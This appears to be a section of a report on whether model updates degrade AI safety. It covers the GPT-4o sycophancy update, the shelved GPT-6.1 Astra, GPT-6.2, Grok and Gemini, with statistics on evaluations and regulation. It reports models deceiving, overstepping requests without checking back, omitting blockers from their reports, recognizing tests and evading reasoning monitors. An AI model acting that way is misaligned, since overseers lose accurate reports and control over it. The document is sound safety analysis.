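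Willison had criticized the first account as thin, but he compared the second to a good report on a service outage. He thought the biggest mistake was putting the results of automated tests and user trials ahead of the testers' judgment. That is a fair criticism of this decision, but it does not show that testers' unease is a reliable warning in general. Testers may also have had doubts about updates that turned out well, and nobody has published a count of those.

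The case is still the best evidence that a developer's tests can miss a decline in a model's behaviour. OpenAI's test results looked good, but the model behaved worse than before, and users encountered the problem within days. The main gap in the evidence is that OpenAI published no sycophancy scores for either version, so outsiders cannot tell how large the decline was.

OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to let problems such as deception, unreliability and bad personality block a launch, even when the evidence is only qualitative. It also planned to let volunteers try some updates before release. In its system card for GPT-5, OpenAI reports significant progress in reducing sycophancy, and independent researchers found that GPT-5 treated deluded users better than GPT-4o did.

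### An update that OpenAI stopped

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, about a month after GPT-6 Astra, but confirmed on 28 September that it would not. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Ray, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, 2026). It showed what OpenAI considered high levels of deception and would go beyond what people had asked without checking back for directions. It was also more prone to deception than previous models (Jackson, *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, 2026).

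By then OpenAI was testing for faults of this kind. For GPT-6 Astra, it describes an alignment evaluation that a model had to pass before staff could use it internally. In 2025, the company had used its deception tests more to track overall progress than to block releases directly. The decision on GPT-6.1 suggests that the change affected what OpenAI released, because the company gave up a planned product over behaviour unrelated to malicious users.

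The new fault may be closely related to the improvement OpenAI wanted. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that people expected GPT-6.1 to be much better than GPT-6 Astra at handling tasks without human help. An agent that needs less help will ask fewer questions, and the same tendency, slightly stronger, could make it continue when it ought to ask permission. If so, GPT-6.1 resembled GPT-4o in April 2025, which training for approval had made too eager to please. This explanation is speculative, and it accounts for the overstepping better than for the deception.

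It is also unclear how much of GPT-6.1 came from retraining an existing model. The version number suggests a modest revision of GPT-6 Astra, but Jain's remarks do not establish whether OpenAI trained the older model further or built much of GPT-6.1 separately. Ray and Gangwar describe the release as cancelled, while Japan Today's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* calls it delayed. GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November, and "delayed" would be the better word if OpenAI made it by repairing GPT-6.1.

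Researchers outside the company can compare only the versions it releases, so they can underestimate how often retraining reduces safety. Suppose a developer trains ten candidates, three of them are less safe than the current model, and its tests stop two of those three. Customers receive eight new versions, one of which is worse. An outsider would calculate that 12.5% of updates reduce safety, although training reduced it in 30% of cases. Customers need to know the first figure, but the second is better evidence of whether retraining tends to damage a model.

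### An update released with known faults

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and a smaller model, GPT-6.2 Sol, in November 2026. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that both scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks. In two tests, however, they more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers this kind of behaviour in a section called "Blocker Deception".

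These two changes don't cancel out. Suppose an agent is asked to add up sales from twelve regional offices but finds only eleven files. If it reports the total without mentioning the missing office, the answer may look normal, and the manager has no reason to check it. An improper action can do more damage at once, but people may be more likely to notice it. To decide whether the update is an improvement, a customer would need to know how often each fault occurs in their own work and how much harm it does.

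OpenAI found that adding instructions to Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduced the omissions. Like the emergency prompt change in April 2025, this fix left the model's weights unchanged, but this time OpenAI had already measured the fault. Anyone who runs the model without equivalent instructions may therefore still see the original behaviour.

Before release, OpenAI saw regressions in resistance to jailbreaks and adjusted both new models' refusal boundaries for high-risk requests, according to the system card summary quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026). The models had apparently lost at least some of GPT-6 Astra's improvement in resisting jailbreaks before the adjustment. Mowshowitz, who writes detailed reviews of AI companies' safety reports, describes the problem as partly mitigated. A stricter boundary can block more dangerous requests without making the model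 better at recognizing disguised ones, and the model may also refuse more legitimate users.

Even the unchanged scores are hard to interpret, because GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than GPT-6 Astra of recognizing when it was being tested. Suppose a model misbehaves only when it does not recognize a test. A measured misbehavior rate of 5% would then imply a true rate of 10% if the model recognized half the tests, and 20% if it recognized three-quarters. These numbers are invented, and a model that recognizes a test may behave the same anyway, but the example illustrates why Mowshowitz regards similar scores as a sign of losing ground. OpenAI also found that GPT-6.2 Astra was better than its predecessor at evading monitors of its written reasoning in some tests, which weakens another check.

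OpenAI also describes retraining that made its models safer. In an account of models that work on long tasks, it reports that its models became worse at remembering instructions as a task went on, and that training them specifically to remember produced a model that stayed aligned for longer. The company also built adversarial tests from failures it had observed, and found that improving its models' performance on those tests led to safer behaviour after deployment. This retraining was a repair, aimed at a particular fault and checked in actual use. If OpenAI also checked for damage elsewhere, it would meet the standard of reliability-centred maintenance better than the April 2025 update did.

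### A decline that Google published

Google disclosed a regression without an incident prompting it to. In its 2025 model card for a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash, it reported declines from Gemini 2.0 Flash of 4.1% in text-to-text safety and 9.6% in image-to-text safety. Both are automated tests of how often a model's answers break Google's safety rules, the first for written prompts and the second for prompts that include an image.

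Google told the news site TechCrunch that part of the decline came from false positives, acceptable answers that the automated test had marked as violations. It also acknowledged that the new model sometimes produced prohibited content when a user explicitly asked for it. In its later technical report on the Gemini 2.5 family, Google said it had trained these models to refuse fewer harmless questions and warned that this could affect automated safety scores. The comparison of GPT-4o with GPT-5 raised the same difficulty.

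The published changes are also hard to judge without the underlying rates. If the 4.1% is in percentage points, it would multiply a violation rate of 1% by about five but raise a rate of 40% by only about a tenth. Gemini 2.5 Flash was a successor model, so the result is only indirect evidence about retraining. It is valuable mainly because Google published an unfavourable comparison that customers would have struggled to make themselves.

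### Grok and the instructions around a model

In July 2025 Grok, xAI's chatbot on the social network X, posted antisemitic remarks and praised Hitler. In a public statement on 12 July, xAI blamed an update to code that fed instructions to the Grok account on X, and said the fault was independent of the underlying language model. The update was active for about 16 hours. To outsiders, the posts could easily have looked like the result of bad retraining.

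According to xAI, outdated code had added instructions telling Grok not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct, and to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering. Grok then tended to echo extremist views that users posted. The company found the lines chiefly responsible by testing the instructions with different parts removed, and it deleted the outdated code.

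By xAI's account, the incident came from a faulty update to Grok's instructions, not from retraining. The behaviour followed a change in the instructions, and xAI's experiments traced it to particular lines. This is better evidence than the fact that changing the instructions helped, which doesn't prove that they caused the problem. OpenAI's emergency prompt change in April 2025 also helped, although that fault came from training. However, both pieces of evidence about Grok come from xAI, which had an obvious interest in showing that its model was sound.

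The model and its instructions are also harder to separate than xAI's wording implies. An instruction to match the tone of a post does not mention Hitler, and a less compliant model might not have followed it that far. Elon Musk, who controls xAI, said at the time that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts", which describes a weakness in the model. Most likely, the new instructions triggered the incident and the model's compliance let it become so bad. Running the same instructions on several models would show how much the instructions and the model each contributed.

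### Why these cases cannot give a failure rate

OpenAI's five major updates to GPT-4o are the closest we have here to a count of all attempts. If the April 2025 update was one of the five and the other four went well, the failure rate was 20%. The 95% interval runs from about 0.5% to 72%, and it is valid only if the five are a random sample of updates, but all of them were large changes to one model's personality and helpfulness. The count also leaves out smaller adjustments and system prompt edits, and nobody has shown that the other four updates caused no hidden fault.

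OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page gives a more recent but still partial list. In late 2026 it included an October update to GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, another update to Luna dated 29 October, and an addendum for GPT-6.1 Terra. A researcher could use the list to count documented updates, but not undocumented changes or candidates that OpenAI trained and abandoned. The FDA's software recall data also lacked a total number of changes to compare against.

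Developers are also much more likely to publish a detailed report about a harmful update than about a harmless one. Suppose a company makes 100 updates, five of which do harm. If it publishes detailed reports on four of the harmful updates and one harmless one, 80% of the reports describe harm, although only 5% of the updates caused it. Reading more reports would not correct this bias, because they would probably be selected in the same way.

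Faults that many people can see are more likely to become public. Millions of people could notice that ChatGPT had begun to flatter them, and anyone on X could read Grok's posts. A model that has stopped refusing a rare request in Hindi might go unreported for months. OpenAI confirmed its decision about GPT-6.1 Astra only after the *Wall Street Journal* had reported it. Jackson argues that a private company should not decide alone whether to release a potentially dangerous product. An outside body responsible for that decision would also learn about the candidates that failed.

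Public incident registers have these gaps too when they rely on the news. OECD's *OpenAI Pauses Astra AI Model Over Autonomous Cyberattack Risks* (2026), an entry in a monitor that records both incidents and hazards, is an AI-generated summary of a news article about a pause in the model's development because it could carry out cyberattacks. Counting this as a failed update would confuse a gain in capability with the loss of a restraint.

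The number of reported failures is a poor basis for ranking developers by safety, because a company that disclosed nothing would contribute no cases. OpenAI appears in these cases more often than its competitors, but it also explained the GPT-4o failure at length and published unfavourable results for GPT-6.2.

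## Whether anyone can tell that an update made a model less safe

OpenAI learned within days that its April 2025 update had made ChatGPT sycophantic, because millions of people were using it. A smaller fault is much harder to notice. If an update doubled a model's rate of harmful answers from 1% to 2%, a developer who gave each version 330 test prompts would have less than a one in five chance of detecting the increase.

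### How many prompts a comparison needs

A test score is only an estimate, because another set of prompts would have given a slightly different result. Before comparing two versions, a tester has to decide how many false alarms and missed changes to accept. The usual choice is a 5% chance of a false alarm if nothing has changed (the significance level) and an 80% chance of detecting the change if it is real (the power). *Statistical primer*, a guide to sample sizes, gives an approximate formula for the number of independent prompts per version:

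n = [1.96√(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.842√(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)².

Here p₁ and p₂ are the true rates of harmful answers, p̄ is their average, and 1.96 and 0.842 are the values for a 5% significance level and 80% power. For a rise from 1% to 2%, the numerator is (0.3369 + 0.1446)², or about 0.232, and the denominator is 0.0001, so the tester needs about 2,300 prompts per version. Detecting a rise from 1% to 1.5% would take about 7,750. With 330 prompts, the number Qi and colleagues used in their fine-tuning experiments, the rate would have to rise from 1% to about 4.6% for the same 80% chance of detection.

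Giving both versions the same prompts can reduce the number. If the versions get different prompts, one may receive more of the difficult ones by chance. With shared prompts, a tester can ignore those that both versions pass or both fail, and count only the negative flips and the repairs. If b is the share of prompts that are negative flips and c is the share that are repairs, the formula becomes

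n = [1.96√(b + c) + 0.842√(b + c − (b − c)²)]² / (b − c)².

A dental trial protocol, *Evaluation of different methods for the diagnosis of primary caries lesions*, uses this formula to compare two ways of examining the same teeth. If an update fixes no failures and adds new ones on 1% of prompts, b is 0.01, c is 0, and the tester needs about 780 shared prompts. If the two versions' failures are independent, b is 0.0198, c is 0.0098, and the tester needs about 2,320. Most updates probably fall between these cases, since a retrained model usually keeps many of its old weaknesses.

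Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends this kind of question-by-question comparison for language models. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, found that randomness in a model's answers typically adds more noise than the choice of questions. Averaging several answers to each question can therefore reveal differences several times smaller.

However, repeated answers and reworded questions do not count as new independent prompts. *evalci* (2026), which describes a program for comparing test results, reports that properly accounting for repetition can make the standard error more than three times as large as the one researchers usually publish. A tester would need nine times as much data to offset a threefold increase.

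### Scores that move when nothing important has changed

Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, gave 876 harmful prompts to four open models. Each model answered every prompt 20 times, with five random seeds at each of four temperatures (settings for how randomly it chooses words). Another model labelled each response as a refusal, partial help or full compliance. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of prompts received more than one label across the 20 runs. At temperature zero, where a model should always choose the most probable word, the label still changed for 5% to 12% of prompts, though some of those changes came from the labelling model rather than the model being tested.

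Fewer labels would change between two runs than across five or twenty, but a developer counting negative flips still has to allow for this variation. Larsen found the instability concentrated in certain subjects, with nearly nine in ten requests for copyrighted material unstable, compared with none of the 15 about self-harm. A test with many copyright prompts will be noisier than one about self-harm.

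Retraining adds another source of variation. For *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned two small models on Alpaca and Dolly, five times for each combination, changing only the random seed between runs. They gave the models 440 harmful requests. In the most extreme case, after four passes through Dolly, a Llama model complied with 73% of the requests with one seed and 82% with another. Fine-tuning still made every combination substantially more harmful than the original model, so the variation casts doubt only on the exact size of the damage.

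A company releasing one fine-tuned model can test that model and ignore other random seeds. A researcher who claims that one dataset is safer than another has to train several copies on each with different seeds, because a single result may come from a lucky seed. Fraser and colleagues also trained a model on its own answers to the same questions, which repeated the training process with very little new content. This did much less harm than training on the original human-written answers, so the process alone could not explain most of the damage.

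A model's safety score can depend more on the judge that labels its answers than on the model itself. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (Khan and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) took the prompts from five safety benchmarks and scored the answers to each set with every benchmark's judge. One benchmark's own judge labelled 97% of the answers to its prompts unsafe, while two other judges labelled 45% and 12% of the same answers unsafe. For 8 of the 13 models, changing the judge moved the scores more than changing the prompts did. One model fine-tuned for finance moved across nine places in the safety ranking, depending on the combination of prompts and judge.

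Even rewording the judge's instructions can change the result. Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, wrote 12 versions of the instructions with the same definition of harm and gave them to the same judge. The share of the same DeepSeek V3 answers that the judge classified as harmful ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%.

A developer comparing two versions of a model can at least keep the judge and its instructions fixed. A customer who compares a fine-tuned model's test result with a figure from the original developer's safety report usually can't, and would do better to retest the original model using the same judge and instructions.

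### A test calibrated with known amounts of damage

*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) checks its measure of changes in a model's stable tendencies the way a laboratory checks a scale, by making sure that it reads zero when empty and gives the right reading for known weights. The main experiments cover three tendencies: whether the model declines resources and power that its task doesn't require, whether it accepts being stopped or modified, and whether it refuses harmful requests. They test the first two with 30 questions each, in six wordings, and the third with 35 requests. A separate model labels the replies.

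For the null test, Kaplan gave every question to the same model twice and compared the two sets of answers. In 40 comparisons on the questions about resources and power, the two scores typically differed by about three percentage points. The 95% interval for the difference wrongly excluded zero in two of the 40, as expected by chance.

To damage models by a known amount, Kaplan then fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B and Llama 3.1 8B on 6,000 answers to medical questions, with a chosen share subtly harmful and the rest correct. The table shows how the share of acceptable answers about resources and power changed, in percentage points, compared with the same model trained only on correct advice.

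| Harmful share of the training answers | Qwen, reasoning on | Qwen, reasoning off | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 | −4.7 | not tested |
| 50% | −0.9 | −15.0 | not tested |
| 75% | −1.2 | −30.4 | −18.6 |
| 90% | −8.7 | −36.1 | −26.5 |
| 100% | −12.1 | −42.9 | −30.6 |

Qwen, unlike Llama, has a setting that lets it write out its reasoning before it answers. With reasoning on, Qwen seemed unaffected until 90% of the medical answers were harmful. With reasoning off, the same weights produced clearly different behavior at much lower doses. As few as 256 tokens of reasoning hid most of the change when 75% of the answers were harmful. Kaplan suggests either that fine-tuning mainly altered the model's direct answers, because the training examples contained no reasoning, or that reasoning allows the original safety training to take effect again. In either case, a company that tests a model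 with reasoning on and then turns it off to save money has not tested the version its customers use.

The single overall score failed to show a clear decline in a smaller preliminary run, which covered seven tendencies with reasoning on. After training on entirely harmful advice, the model's score for resources and power fell by about 18 points and its acceptance of oversight by about 16, but the overall score fell by only 2.6 points, with an interval from −8.2 to +2.4. If the seven tendencies counted equally and the other five stayed the same, these two falls would lower the average by about five points, within that run's margin of error. Kaplan chose these two tendencies because they had moved most, and choosing that way tends to exaggerate an effect, so the main experiments used new questions. In those experiments, the score for resources and power fell by 12 points.

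If a developer tests seven tendencies separately at the 5% level and nothing has changed, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 30% (1 − 0.95⁷). Dividing the 5% among the seven tests brings that chance back to about 5%, but detecting a rise from 1% to 2% in any one tendency then takes about 3,700 prompts per version, or nearly 26,000 for all seven.

The result most relevant to maintenance is that fine-tuning on correct advice lowered the refusal rate on harmful requests, by 19 percentage points for Llama and 31 for Qwen with reasoning off. These findings were exploratory and based on only 35 requests, but they agree with earlier experiments in which harmless data weakened refusals. They are easy to overlook because Kaplan's main comparisons use the model trained on correct advice as the baseline.

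The null test compares a model with itself, so the judge's mistakes are bound to match. Kaplan argues that the test demonstrates that a judge's mistakes matter little as long as they are the same before and after an update, but it can't show whether they stay the same when the model changes. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports that judges' accuracy depends heavily on which model they are judging and the attack used on it. Suppose two versions each give harmful answers to 10% of prompts. If the judge catches 80% of the old version's harmful answers but only half of the new version's, because the new version adds polite warnings, the measured rate falls from 8% to 5% with no improvement in safety. People could check for this by labelling a sample of answers from both versions.

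Someone with access to a model's weights can also look for changes in its internal activity. In Kaplan's experiments, one measure of this activity rose steadily with the share of harmful advice in the training data, even when Qwen's reasoning hid the change. However, training on correct advice had already moved the measure about twice as far as the harmful advice then did, so a developer who relied on it would get a warning after almost any fine-tuning. Kaplan also calibrated the measure only on deliberate damage to two small models, so its accuracy on a commercial update is unknown.

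### What an outsider can check

A customer who runs a good test also needs to know which model produced the answers. In August 2026, Abraham and Bucknall reported what nine model providers disclose.

| What the provider offers | Providers, out of 9 |
|---|---|
| Versioned or dated model names | 9 |
| Numerical safety results | 7 |
| Safety comparisons between versions | 6 |
| Documentation of a name that stays fixed to one snapshot | 5 |
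| A list of which snapshot each alias points to | 2 |
| Release notes that flag safety-relevant changes | 2 |
| A safety evaluation that names the exact snapshot tested | 1, in part |
| A way to link a served model to its safety evaluation | 0 |

The providers publish a lot about safety, but nobody outside the companies can connect it to the model that answers a particular request. For instance, OpenAI's report on GPT-5 gives results for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main", but does not connect those names to "gpt-5-2025-08-07", a snapshot that programmers can request. Anthropic came closest by naming the snapshot it tested, but customers still have to trust the company that the same weights, instructions and filters are in use.

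A better link is technically possible. Replicate, a company that hosts other developers' models, identifies each version by a hash, a short code calculated from its contents that changes if the contents change. A tester who records the hash can later ask for exactly the same version. Customers could also repeat the tests whenever the hash changes, though a hash can't show that a version is safe.

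Outside testers also risk breaching a provider's terms. Six of the nine providers forbid benchmarking or restrict competing uses broadly enough to discourage it. In a related case, OpenAI warned Fraser and colleagues that their account appeared to be producing political campaign material. Ten questions in their safety test almost certainly triggered the warning, and the researchers left those questions out of the remaining runs.

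One person did the scoring behind these figures, and a co-author then checked it against the evidence. The figures measure disclosure, so they do not show the number of silent updates.

### The disputed GPT-4o snapshot

A dated snapshot should stay the same. Liu (2026), in *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics*, reports that one changed. In the experiment, a model answered questions using strategies such as working step by step or looking for analogies. GPT-4o compared the answers, and a program gave more weight to the strategies it preferred. Liu then measured how much practice on one kind of task altered the weights learned on another:

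γ = ‖w_AB − w_B‖ / ‖w_B‖,

where w_B is the list of weights after practice on task B alone and w_AB is the list after practice on A and then B. In eight runs in May 2026, γ averaged 1.18, which Liu counts as a strong effect. In June, eight runs with the same snapshot name all gave exactly zero. Liu concluded that "the only plausible explanation is a silent model update".

A broken experiment is more plausible. γ is zero only if the two lists of weights are identical. The program chose strategies at random and adjusted the weights after each judgment, so separate rounds of practice should almost never produce identical weights. But if the program received no usable judgments, the weights would never change and γ would be zero every time. Liu discarded another GPT-4o result, which had zero accuracy and exactly zero spread in the weights, as a "data artifact".

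Liu had also reached GPT-4o through an intermediary, api2d, which could have returned errors, changed the format of the replies or sent the requests to another model. On 27 June, Liu repeated the experiment through a different service, DMXAPI, and the strong effect returned. A change by OpenAI to the snapshot in June would fit both results only if OpenAI reversed it within weeks or the two services were using different models. Liu calls the repeat an official replication in one place but writes elsewhere that nobody attempted an official replication.

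None of this proves that OpenAI left the snapshot alone. A convincing test would send the same prompts on the same day through OpenAI's own service and through the intermediary, and keep every raw reply. Even a real change in behaviour can have causes other than retraining. Claude Sonnet 4 gave worse answers in August 2025, and Anthropic later traced the problem to three bugs, one of which misrouted up to 16% of requests.

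### Regression suites and release gates

A regression suite is a set of tests that a team repeats after every change, and a release gate blocks the change if the results fall below a set standard. *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) proposes that customers use both before they accept a provider's update. A company with a coding assistant might require 95% of its database code to pass, every file to have the right format, and no security violations. It would check each requirement separately, so better code could not make up for a security fault.

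Their evidence is a trial of 25 prompts on seven Claude models. Some newer models failed formatting tasks, while results on database and login code were steadier. The trial shows that a small test suite can find differences between versions, but not that gates prevent harm, since the team blocked no real update and had no comparison group. They also saw one function pass its tests one day and fail the next, which they took as a sign of a silent change. Chance could also explain the failure, since identical prompts had given different results in their other runs.

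Requiring zero violations in testing also gives weaker assurance than it seems to. If a model passes 25 independent security tests, its true violation rate could still be as high as 11% (the 95% upper confidence limit), because a model with that rate would pass all 25 about 5% of the time. With 300 tests, the limit would be about 1%.

OpenAI's releases are better evidence. OpenAI stopped GPT-6.1 Astra because of its test results, so release tests can block a bad update even when the company has to give up a planned product. The GPT-4o update of April 2025 passed because no release test covered sycophancy. OpenAI may also have a working safeguard in its fine-tuning service. When Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on Alpaca and Dolly, the model became less harmful, and the training log recorded a safety evaluation. They could not see what OpenAI had done, so they could not tell whether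 the improvement came from a pass/fail check, a filter or extra training.

Another proposal, from *RADE* (Abbas, Hassani and Awad, 2026), is to treat severe failures as fixed limits that no gain elsewhere can offset. This would stop a developer from accepting a dangerous new fault because the average had improved, but the paper does not show that it works in practice. Developers should also keep some tests out of training, because training a model against a detector can hide a fault instead of removing it.

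### Staged rollout and rollback

In a staged rollout, a provider gives the new version to a small share of users first. This limits how many people a fault can reach and tests the model in real use instead of on artificial prompts. It can also reveal rarer faults than a test suite can. Suppose one conversation in 100,000 goes badly wrong and an update doubles that rate. By the formula for separate prompts, detecting the change would take about 2.4 million conversations with each version. ChatGPT has enough users for that, but a company with 5,000 conversations a day would need more than a year.

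The provider also has to recognize a bad conversation when it happens. OpenAI tried its sycophantic update on a small group first, and the users seemed to like it. Staged rollouts have a clear rationale, but this one, the best-documented case, failed to reveal the problem.

The evidence for rollback is stronger, because OpenAI restored the earlier GPT-4o in about a day. But rollback helps only after someone notices the fault, and it cannot undo what an agent has already deleted or sent. Customers can return to an old model version only while some provider still serves it. Anthropic withdrew Claude 3 Haiku from its own service in April 2026, while Amazon's service listed it until September.

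### Changes approved in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets the maker of an AI medical device seek approval for future changes by submitting a predetermined change control plan. The plan describes the changes, explains how the maker will develop and test them, and assesses their risks. If the FDA authorizes the plan, the maker can make those changes without a new application. Congress wrote this arrangement into law in 2022.

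For example, a plan could let a company retrain a kidney-failure model on recent patients, provided the new version misses no more cases and raises no more false alarms than the old one. This is close to reliability-centred maintenance, because the company has to justify the task and choose the test before it starts work. Regulators already use these plans, but only a comparison of devices with and without them would show whether they prevent harmful updates. The method would be harder to apply to a general chatbot, because nobody can list everything people use it for.

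### What EU rules require after a change

The EU's AI Act has a similar provision for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. The provider must repeat the official assessment after a substantial modification, meaning an unplanned change that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. If a system keeps learning in use, changes that the provider planned and documented in the original assessment do not count as substantial. The rules were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest for most such systems.

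The Act already requires providers of general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, to keep their technical documentation up to date. Providers of the most powerful models must also evaluate them and reduce serious risks. The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026. The Act does not require providers to seek approval for each update. Under a voluntary code of practice, signatories are expected to update their risk assessment before releasing a deliberate change that materially alters what a model can do or tends to do.

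Abraham and Bucknall object that the rules depend on words like "material" without defining them in terms of behaviour. A provider may also need to run the full set of tests to find out whether a change was material enough to require them. The Commission's one-third threshold for companies that modify someone else's model mainly concerns fine-tuning and misses many changes to prompts, filters and routing. It would also miss most of the damage in the fine-tuning experiments, which used far less computation than the threshold.

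Abraham and Bucknall propose replacing the vague wording with three triggers. A large change in abilities or refusals would require a full new evaluation, a measurable drift in behaviour would require new documentation, and any change to a component such as the system prompt or a filter would require disclosure. They also want legal protection for researchers who test models in good faith. They offer their numerical thresholds only as illustrations, and nobody has tried the system. The component trigger would be the easiest to apply, because a provider knows when it has edited a prompt. The drift trigger would first need to be tested on an unchanged model, because a threshold set too low would require new documentation even when nothing had changed.
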